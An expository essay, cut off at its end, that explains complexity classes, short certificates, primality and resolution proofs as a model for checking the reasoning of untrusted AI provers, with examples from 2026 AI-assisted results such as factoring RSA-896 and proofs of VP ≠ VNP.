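# Short certificates, game trees and interactive proofs as a model of checkable AI reasoning

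## What checking an answer costs, and the classes P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Computational complexity theory measures how much time and memory a problem requires, and it treats finding an answer and checking someone else's answer as separate tasks. A completed sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to solve, because anyone can look along the rows, columns and boxes and confirm that no digit repeats. A strong chess move is harder to check because its strength depends on what follows every reply the opponent might make, and the written move includes none of that information. A weaker player who wants to be sure the move is strong has to work through all of those replies or trust the stronger player.

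People who supervise AI systems face the same difficulty once the systems solve problems that their supervisors cannot. The field calls the task of accurately supervising the training of increasingly powerful models scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) treats the AI model as a strong but untrusted *prover* that has to convince a weak but trusted *verifier*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) brought this comparison into AI safety in *AI safety via debate*. They replaced the human judge with a simple kind of algorithm and asked which questions it could then settle.

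### Verifiers and certificates

A *decision problem* is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. For example, "Does this network contain k people who are all friends with one another?" is a decision problem whose input is a network and a number k. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of n, the size of the input. Exponential functions eventually grow much faster than polynomials. When n is 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains every decision problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

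Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. This friendship problem is the main example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Trying every group is hopeless, since even a network of 1,000 people contains more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300, and Fortnow notes that nobody has a significantly faster method. Nobody knows whether the problem is in P. But if somebody proposes a list of 300 names, a computer can check it in an instant by looking up all 44,850 pairs.

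That list is a *certificate* (also called a witness), a string that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. The procedure that looks up the pairs is the verifier. A decision problem is in NP (nondeterministic polynomial time) if there is a polynomial-time verifier V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x of size n, the answer is "yes" exactly when some string y of length at most p(n) makes V accept (x, y).

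The words "exactly when" mean that every true "yes" has a short certificate and that no string will make the verifier accept a false "yes". The definition doesn't limit the effort of finding y or restrict who supplies it, so a verifier can safely take certificates from an untrusted source.

Rejecting a certificate establishes much less than accepting one. If two people on the list are strangers, that list fails, but another might succeed. Confirming that the network contains no such group means ruling out every candidate. Claims of this form make up the class coNP, in which the answer is "yes" exactly when *every* string y passes the check. A single y that fails the check refutes a false coNP claim, but nobody knows a general way to give the true ones a short certificate.

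### "There is" and "for all"

NP claims begin with "there is" and coNP claims with "for all". The chess player's claim alternates between the two: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every further reply, and so on until checkmate. Complexity theorists sort problems by how many times a claim switches between the two phrases. In the table, ∃ stands for "there is", ∀ for "for all", and V is always a polynomial-time check. In every row except the last, each y and z is a string of polynomial length.

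| Class | Pattern | A question of this form |
|---|---|---|
| P | V(x) | Are these 300 people all friends with one another? |
| NP | ∃y V(x, y) | Does the network contain k mutual friends? |
| coNP | ∀y V(x, y) | Is the network free of any such group? |
| Σ₂P | ∃y ∀z V(x, y, z) | Does some circuit with at most k gates match this circuit on every input? |
| PSPACE | ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ …, polynomially many | Can the first player force a win in a game of polynomially many moves? |
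| EXPTIME | The same alternation, exponentially many moves | Can the first player force a win when play may last exponentially long, though each position fits in polynomial memory? |

The *polynomial hierarchy* is the union of all classes with a fixed number of switches. NP and coNP form its first level. The second level consists of Σ₂P and the matching class for claims that start with "for all".

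The more familiar definition of PSPACE is the class of all problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. This connects to games because a computer can reuse memory but not time. A game of 50 turns with 30 legal choices at each has more than 10⁷³ lines of play, but a program that works through them one at a time needs to store only the current line and which choices it has already tried. Polynomial memory is therefore enough to evaluate polynomially many alternations. Conversely, a classic theorem shows that every polynomial-memory computation can be expressed as a claim of this alternating form. EXPTIME, the largest class in the table, contains every problem that an algorithm can solve in at most 2 to the power p(n) steps for some polynomial p.

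A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem therefore gives a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The friendship problem is complete for NP, as are deciding whether three colors are enough to color a map and tens of thousands of other problems.

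### Which separations are proved

Four of these classes form a chain, P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, and each inclusion has a short proof. A problem in P is also in NP because the verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. A problem in NP is also in PSPACE because polynomial memory is enough to try every possible certificate in turn, erasing each before writing the next. A problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ distinct states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a polynomial-memory algorithm that finishes must do so within exponential time.

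P ≠ EXPTIME is also a theorem. An exponential-time algorithm can take the description of any polynomial-time algorithm, simulate it on that description, and return the opposite answer. It disagrees with every polynomial-time algorithm on at least one input, so the problem it solves is outside P. At least one of the three inclusions in the chain must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which one.

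Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP and NP ≠ PSPACE. The second belief is the strongest because it implies the other two. P and PSPACE each stay the same if the "yes" and "no" answers to every problem in them are swapped, so if NP equaled either class, it would also equal coNP.

AI systems settled so many questions in this field during the autumn of 2026 that any list of open questions needs a date. P versus NP was still open as of December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* and Fortnow's post of that day. NP versus coNP must also be open, since separating them would have settled P versus NP.

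On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow's index of the theoretical computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 families, and none of them separates P, NP, coNP or PSPACE from one another. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the release, if the proofs held up, was more progress than the previous three decades combined, but that none of it brought P versus NP closer to being resolved.

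The closest result to a proof that P ≠ NP came on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI published computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP and VNP are algebraic analogues of P and NP. They contain families of polynomials instead of yes-or-no questions, and computations use only addition and multiplication. The proofs concern the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Anthropic's proof shows that any algebraic circuit for the permanent must have size at least 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

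The result does not carry over to P and NP because, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits. A fast randomized test can determine whether an algebraic circuit of this kind computes anything other than zero, but the matching question for a logic circuit only two layers deep is NP-complete. Fortnow concludes that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, including NP and PSPACE.

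Researchers disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) was 96% confident that P ≠ NP, down from 97% before AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, and up from 95% before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) described a feeling that a proof "is not far".

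In between, OpenAI had proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a kind of result that Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The bound somewhat weakens Fortnow's argument, since it too rules out infinitely many algorithms at once, though only algebraic ones. Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about when a proof will arrive, but both are confident that P ≠ NP.

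### Worst cases and human checkers

All of these classes describe worst cases as inputs grow. If a problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm solves *every* large instance quickly, but the instances that people meet in practice may be much easier. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of satisfiability, mixed-integer programming and the traveling salesman problem. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to use. If the group size in the friendship problem is fixed at 300, trying every group takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial in n but too many for any computer to finish.

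A polynomial-time algorithm is also only a stand-in for a person. It applies the same rule to every input, whereas people tire, skip lines and are persuaded by confident but wrong arguments. Irving and colleagues describe their own complexity arguments as "analogies only", which seems right. A complexity class can show that a form of checking is infeasible in general, even for a tireless checker. It can also show what would be possible if people judged reliably, but whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

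### Checkable steps, short proofs and easy searches

When people call a proof checkable, they may mean that each step can be checked on its own, that the whole proof is short, or that the proof was easy to find. A proof can have some of these properties without having all of them.

Checkable steps are the easiest to get, because each line in the transcript of any computation follows from the line before by a fixed rule. A program that searches an entire game tree produces such a transcript, and every line would pass a check. But the transcript may be exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier could not read all of it.

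Some very long proofs are nevertheless within reach of a machine. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, in November 2026. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every inference, so the length that defeats a human reader is no obstacle to the checker. (Strictly speaking, a single theorem has no growth rate. For one proof, "short" can only mean short enough for the checker at hand.)

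A proof can also be short and very hard to find. For decades number theorists tried to rule out Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would upset many results about prime numbers. According to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, an internal OpenAI model then did it in eight pages, and mathematicians soon cut the argument to six pages and then five. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P ≠ NP. The episode is an excellent illustration of the gap between finding and checking a proof, but it is weak evidence that P ≠ NP, because one proof that people missed shows little about how search time grows across all inputs, and a machine did find the proof in the end.

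Certificates in NP are short by definition, and the P versus NP question is whether they are always easy to find. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if P = NP, an algorithm could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Even P = NP would not help with a theorem whose shortest proof is astronomically long.

### What a grader sees

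Developers train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and can reward that reasoning in two ways. Under *outcome supervision*, the training signal depends only on the final answer. Under *process supervision*, a person or another model grades the individual steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a 12-step legal argument, which needs 12 correct-or-incorrect labels under process supervision but only one, on the regulatory verdict, under outcome supervision. A *local grader* is a human or model that accepts or rejects one step after seeing only that step and its immediate context.

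Outcome supervision has large advantages when finished answers can be checked reliably. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. One correct attempt is enough if a verifier can pick it out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares this situation to NP, but cautions that the similarity is structural and not a formal equivalence. Without a verifier, a majority vote among the attempts does not help much, because the model cannot distinguish its correct answers from its plausible wrong ones.

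A good check on finished answers cannot, in general, be turned into a good check on individual steps. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with an example from circuit satisfiability, the task of finding inputs to a logic circuit that make its output 1. Checking a complete set of inputs only requires running the circuit. But if a solver fixes the inputs one at a time, a grader judging the latest choice has to decide whether any setting of the remaining inputs makes the output 1. This is another satisfiability problem, and the paper shows that the grading task is NP-complete. Even a fast, general grader that never rejected a good step but caught bad ones with only modest probability would yield fast randomized algorithms for all of NP, and hardly anyone believes such algorithms exist.

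How much a local grader can do therefore depends on what counts as a "correct" step. In a derivation, a step is correct if it follows from earlier lines, and a grader who can see those lines can often tell. If every step is correct and the premises are true, the conclusion is true, so checking the steps separately is enough to check the reasoning as a whole. In a search, a step is correct if it leads to the goal, which depends on everything that might come after it. A chess novice with a rulebook can confirm that every move in a game was legal without knowing which moves were good.

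## Factoring RSA-896 and other answers with short certificates

Factoring a large number takes a long search, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. RSA encryption depends on this difference. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and whoever finds the primes can work out the private key. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold the system, published a series of such products as a challenge.

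On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. The two records fell 16 days apart, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two prime factors, which have 135 digits each.

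### Ten days of searching

Weis used the general number field sieve, the fastest known method for numbers of this size on ordinary computers. It relies on finding numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). If N divides neither x − y nor x + y, the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is a factor of N other than 1 and N.

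Dividing 41² by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² by 1649 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference 114 − 80 is 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1649 = 17 × 97.

The two remainders, 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5², combined into a square because both consist of small primes. Most candidates are useless. For example, 42² leaves 115, or 5 × 23, which the search could use only if it found another remainder containing 23. For a 270-digit number, nearly all the work is sifting through candidates for the rare useful ones. The number field sieve makes useful candidates more common by moving part of the calculation into other number systems, where the numbers to be factored are smaller.

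Claude's contribution was engineering. It adapted CADO-NFS, an existing implementation of the sieve, to run on GPUs, according to technews's *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account. Claude then ran the computation as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs.

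The sieve itself did not improve, so its running time still grows roughly as

exp((64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, but slower than an exponential. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896 and would take about 900 GPU-years on the same hardware. That fits Weis's warning that many organizations with GPU data centers can now break 1,024-bit keys. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the 2,048-bit keys in standard use are about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard to factor as RSA-896.

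### One multiplication

To check Weis's result, a reader multiplies the two factors and compares the product with RSA-896. A laptop does this in a fraction of a millisecond. By the method taught in school it takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, so a patient person could do it on paper in a few days. The last three digits take less than a minute: the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. (Matching endings would expose many misprints, but only the full product settles the question.)

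We have only Weis's word for the ten days, the 30 GPU-years and Claude's part in the work, but the factorization can be checked without trusting him. RSA-260, the earlier record, is an even better example. The researcher's post about it went viral, and Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, considered whether "good old pencil and paper" had really been enough. One division by the published factor confirms the result either way.

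### Pratt's certificate for a prime

The multiplication proves that RSA-896 is the product of these two numbers, but not that they are prime. Someone who trusts RSA Laboratories to have multiplied exactly two primes needs nothing more, because a number has only one prime factorization. Anyone else needs a proof of primality, and it is far from obvious what a short one would look like. "p is prime" is a "for all" claim, since it means that every number from 2 up to the square root of p fails to divide p. For a 135-digit p there are more than 10⁶⁷ such numbers.

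In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate anyway. The certificate uses a fact about remainders. A number n greater than 2 is prime exactly when there is a number g such that

- gⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and
- for every prime r that divides n − 1, g^((n−1)/r) leaves some other remainder.

These conditions guarantee that n is prime. By the first condition, the remainders of g, g², g³ and so on reach 1 and then repeat, in a cycle whose length divides n − 1. The second condition rules out every smaller divisor, so the cycle has length exactly n − 1, and the powers of g leave every remainder from 1 to n − 1. None of these powers shares a factor with n, since otherwise no later power could leave remainder 1. So no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n, and n is prime. Conversely, number theorists have known since Gauss that every prime has a suitable g.

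Here is the complete certificate for 43. The arrows point to remainders after division by the prime in the first column.

| Prime n | n − 1 | g | Powers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2 × 3 × 7 | 3 | 3⁴² → 1, 3²¹ → 42, 3¹⁴ → 36, 3⁶ → 41 |
| 7 | 2 × 3 | 3 | 3⁶ → 1, 3³ → 6, 3² → 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2² → 1, 2¹ → 2 |

The first row is a proof only if 2, 3 and 7 are prime, so the certificate must also include rows for 7 and 3. The verifier can accept 2 without proof.

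Trial division is quicker for a number as small as 43, but the certificate is quicker for large n because its number of rows grows slowly. Since n − 1 is even, the odd primes that divide it have a product of at most (n − 1)/2. It follows by induction that the whole certificate needs fewer than log₂ n rows, even if it repeats a row each time a prime recurs. For either factor of RSA-896, that means fewer than 448 rows instead of 10⁶⁷ trial divisions. The verifier computes each power by repeated squaring, which takes only a few hundred multiplications.

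*Finding* a Pratt certificate can be hard, because it requires factoring n − 1. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time primality test that needs no certificate. Still, Pratt's result is a reason not to judge a claim by its form alone, since a claim that begins with "for all" may have a short certificate that nobody has thought of yet.

Factoring can be stated as the yes-or-no question of whether N has a factor between 2 and k. The certificate for a "yes" is the factor itself, and the certificate for a "no" is the complete list of N's prime factors, all larger than k, with a Pratt certificate proving that each is prime. Factoring is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA without giving a fast algorithm for the friendship problem.

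### A satisfying assignment

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is *3-SAT*. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three entries with "or" (∨). An entry is a variable or its negation (¬). The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Such a choice is called a *satisfying assignment*.

The assignment a = true, b = true, c = false, d = false satisfies a formula with six clauses in these four variables. The table gives one true entry for each clause.

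| Clause | True entry |
|---|---|
| a ∨ b ∨ c | a |
| a ∨ ¬c ∨ d | a |
| ¬a ∨ b ∨ d | b |
| a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | a |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬c |
| a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d | a |

The work of checking an assignment grows in proportion to the number of clauses. A formula with a million clauses takes a million lookups, and no lookup depends on another. However, a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments to search. If none of them satisfies the formula, there is no comparable certificate to show the verifier, and proving unsatisfiability requires other methods.

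### The exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026 most complexity theorists thought that the search could not be much faster than exponential. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi stated this precisely in 1999 as the *exponential time hypothesis*, which is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

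OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the bound. For a formula with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length, the algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^{O(n log log n/√log n)}.

Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

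Anthropic had a similar result. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon published follow-up proofs that aim for simplicity rather than the best bound.

In theory, then, the gap between finding and checking a satisfying assignment is smaller than most experts had believed. It is still enormous, because the new running time grows faster than any polynomial. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, since it neither provides a polynomial-time algorithm nor shows that none exists.

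The speedup also doesn't carry over to NP as a whole, even though every NP problem translates into 3-SAT. A translation may turn a problem of size n into a formula with, say, n² variables. An algorithm whose exponent is only slightly smaller than n² is then slower than solving the original problem directly in time 2ⁿ, where that is possible. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Getting subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), which is far below OpenAI's bound.

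The refutation also removes the support for many other results. For example, researchers had shown that if the hypothesis is true, nobody can find k mutual friends among n people much faster than by trying every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. Computational Complexity points out that this conclusion may well be correct, but it now needs a different argument.

In practice nothing has changed. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version that achieves the stated bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms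 in the observable universe has about 80. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables.

Fortnow doubts that a later version could be useful. He predicts in Computational Complexity that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind today's practical solvers. These solvers set variables one at a time, and when they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that prevents them from repeating the choices that caused it. They work well on many practical formulas despite having no good worst-case guarantee.

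### Grading the answer and grading the search

When an answer comes with a short certificate, a grader can check the certificate and ignore everything that came before it. A reader can trust the Lean proof of Anthropic's algorithm without reading the 14 million tokens that led to the algorithm. During training, a developer can likewise reward a model for a correct factorization without knowing how the model found it.

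The grader still has to check that the certificate proves the right claim. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean proof and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still subexponential. The assignment in the table proves that the formula is satisfiable, but not that it has only one solution.

A certificate lets a grader check the answer, but not the steps of the search that found it. Suppose a solver working on the six clauses starts with a = false. No clause is false yet, so a local grader, who sees only this step, has no reason to reject it. But the first and fourth clauses now force c to be true, and the second and sixth then require d to be both true and false, so the first step has already ruled out every solution. The grader can work this out for six clauses, but for large formulas, checking whether a step leaves any solution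 possible is NP-complete, as it is for circuits.

The solver may later back up, try a = true and find the satisfying assignment. The certificate is then valid, although the search that produced it included a bad step. In factoring, it is unclear what would count as a bad step. Testing 42 while factoring 1649 produced nothing useful, but the sieve has to test many such candidates to find the few that work.

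The certificate cannot help a local grader who judges each step as it comes, because it does not exist until the search is over. Afterwards it proves that each choice it contains was compatible with a solution, but not that other choices were mistakes. For instance, the certificate in the table has c = false, but a = true, b = false, c = true, d = true also satisfies all six clauses, so a solver who chose c = true after a = true would have done nothing wrong.

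## Proving that no solution exists

One satisfying assignment proves that a formula has a solution, but a failed assignment rules out only itself. The claim that no assignment works is about every possible assignment, which puts it in coNP.

The six clauses in the earlier example have four satisfying assignments. Adding the clause ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d rules out two of them, and adding ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c rules out the other two. With only four variables, a reader can confirm that no satisfying assignment remains by trying all 16 possibilities. Large formulas have too many assignments to try one by one, so a usable proof has to rule out many at once.

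### A refutation, line by line

*Resolution* is a proof method with a single rule. Given two clauses, one containing a variable x and the other containing ¬x, the rule removes x and ¬x and joins everything that remains with "or". So x ∨ A and ¬x ∨ B together give A ∨ B. The rule is safe because if x is false, A must be true, and if x is true, B must be true.

A *refutation* repeats this step until it reaches the empty clause, which has no entries and therefore can't be true. Here is one for the eight clauses.

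| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ∨ b ∨ c | given |
| 2 | a ∨ ¬c ∨ d | given |
| 3 | ¬a ∨ b ∨ d | given |
| 4 | a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | given |
| 5 | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | given |
| 6 | a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d | given |
| 7 | ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d | given |
| 8 | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | given |
| 9 | a ∨ c | 1 and 4, dropping b |
| 10 | a ∨ ¬c | 2 and 6, dropping d |
| 11 | a | 9 and 10, dropping c |
| 12 | ¬a ∨ b | 3 and 7, dropping d |
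| 13 | ¬a ∨ ¬b | 5 and 8, dropping c |
| 14 | ¬a | 12 and 13, dropping b |
| 15 | empty | 11 and 14, dropping a |

Lines 1 and 4 differ only in b. If b is false, line 1 requires a or c to be true, and if b is true, line 4 requires the same, which gives line 9. Line 10 removes d in the same way. Lines 9 and 10 then force a to be true, whatever c is. Lines 12 to 14 force a to be false by the same kind of argument, and line 15 combines the two results into a contradiction.

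To check any of these lines, a local grader needs only the new clause and the two it came from, not the overall plan of the argument.

Lines 9 to 11 use only the original six clauses, so they also prove that a is true in every solution of the smaller formula. The grader had no reason to reject the step when the solver tried a = false, and these three lines provide one.

Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation. A solver that tries both values of each variable, and backtracks whenever a clause becomes false, produces a tree of failed attempts. Reading the tree from its leaves back to the root gives a refutation. But with n variables the tree can have 2ⁿ leaves.

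### How long a refutation has to be

In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow made precise the question of whether a cleverer method could always do better. They defined a *proof system* as any polynomial-time verifier for which a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some string makes the verifier accept. This is the definition of NP without the limit on the certificate's length. Resolution and formal proofs in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, both qualify.

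Cook and Reckhow worked with *tautologies*, formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so proving a formula is equivalent to refuting its negation. They proved that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology.

If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates of unsatisfiability. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then unsatisfiability is in NP, and its NP verifier is such a proof system.

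Particular "for all" claims can still have short proofs, as Pratt's certificates do. But if NP ≠ coNP, then every proof system, even one with the whole of set theory behind it, needs more than polynomial length for some family of unsatisfiable formulas. (This limit applies to written proofs, not to a verifier who can question a prover.)

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short resolution refutation. His example was the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes if no two share a hole. The formula has a variable for each pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids them to share it. For 10 holes, this makes 110 variables and 561 clauses. The length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially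 with n, even though a person can see that the formula is unsatisfiable just by counting pigeons and holes.

Resolution has no convenient way to count. Cook had already found in 1976 that one extra rule fixes this. The *extension rule* lets a proof introduce a new variable to stand for a combination of old ones. The proof can then follow the argument a person might give. Starting with n + 1 pigeons in n holes, a person would remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon left free. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and the new variables describe which pigeon is in which hole. Repeating this step leads to two pigeons in one hole, and the whole proof takes a number of lines that is only polynomial in n.

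So the length of a refutation depends on both the formula and the ideas the proof system can express. Conflict-driven solvers add only clauses that resolution can derive, so by Haken's theorem they need exponential time on pigeonhole formulas unless they use additional techniques. Even a short refutation may be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find resolution refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

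### Two hundred terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem may have the largest gap in this area between proving that a solution exists and proving that none does. The problem, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham offered a $100 prize, is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 cannot all be in the same group. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

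They turned the question into a formula with one variable per number, true for the first group and false for the second. Each triple adds two clauses, one that rules out putting all three numbers in the first group and one that rules out putting them all in the second. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses.

The certificate for 7,824 is a list with one bit per number, 978 bytes in all, and a computer checks it in a second. For 7,825, a proof must rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible divisions, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

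Heule and colleagues first shrank the formula. If a number occurs in only one triple, that triple can be ignored, because the number can be placed last, in whichever group avoids a clash. Doing this repeatedly left 14,672 clauses. Because the two groups are interchangeable, the researchers also put 2,520, the number that occurs most often, into the first group. One solver then split the problem into a million cases and split those again into billions, which a conflict-driven solver solved. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or more than four years of work for a single core.

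A report of "no solution" after a two-day run is not a proof, so the team had the software write out its reasoning in a format called DRAT, in which each line adds or deletes a clause. To check an added clause, the checker usually assumes that all its entries are false and follows the forced values until it reaches a contradiction. In the small example above, this cuts the seven derived lines to four: a ∨ c, a, b and the empty clause. To check b, the checker assumes that b is false. Since a is true, line 3 then requires d and line 7 requires ¬d, which is a contradiction.

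The shorter proof is harder for a local grader to check. Each line in a resolution refutation comes with its two sources, but a DRAT line does not, so the checker may have to search every active clause. DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one after they are added. Putting 2,520 in the first group is an example. This step is valid only because swapping the groups leaves the entire formula unchanged, which nobody can see from two or three clauses.

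The finished proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 20 characters a second without a break would need some 300,000 years to read it. The team checked it by machine and published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. The certificate is about 3,000 times smaller than the proof, which makes it much easier to store and send, but a checker still has to rebuild and process the whole proof.

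Nobody has shown that the proof for 7,825 has to be this long. Someone may yet find an idea that shortens it, as counting shortens the proof of the pigeonhole principle.

### A short proof about infinitely many circuits

Likewise, VP ≠ VNP is the claim that no family of polynomial-size algebraic circuits computes the permanent. There are infinitely many candidates, so a search like the one for 7,825 could never finish. Yet the proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026 are far smaller than the Pythagorean one.

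Anthropic's paper has 70 pages, and the Lean version in the company's repository has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines, as Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later with 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Even at 100 characters a line, Anthropic's code comes to about 7 megabytes, which is less than a ten-millionth of 200 terabytes. (The comparison flatters Lean a little, since Lean code usually builds on libraries of earlier theorems and the computer expands each line before checking it.)

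The proof can be short because it divides the possibilities into two cases, as Computational Complexity explains, instead of examining circuits one by one. An argument about the rank of matrices handles one case. The other uses diagonalization, the technique of disagreeing with every candidate, which also proves P ≠ EXPTIME. Aaronson finds the two companies' techniques similar, although OpenAI's lower bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 on log n compared with Anthropic's 4/3.

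Like the factors of RSA-896, these proofs were hard to find but are quick to check. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, recounted by 新智元, Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. He concluded that it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions entirely.

### What Lean checks

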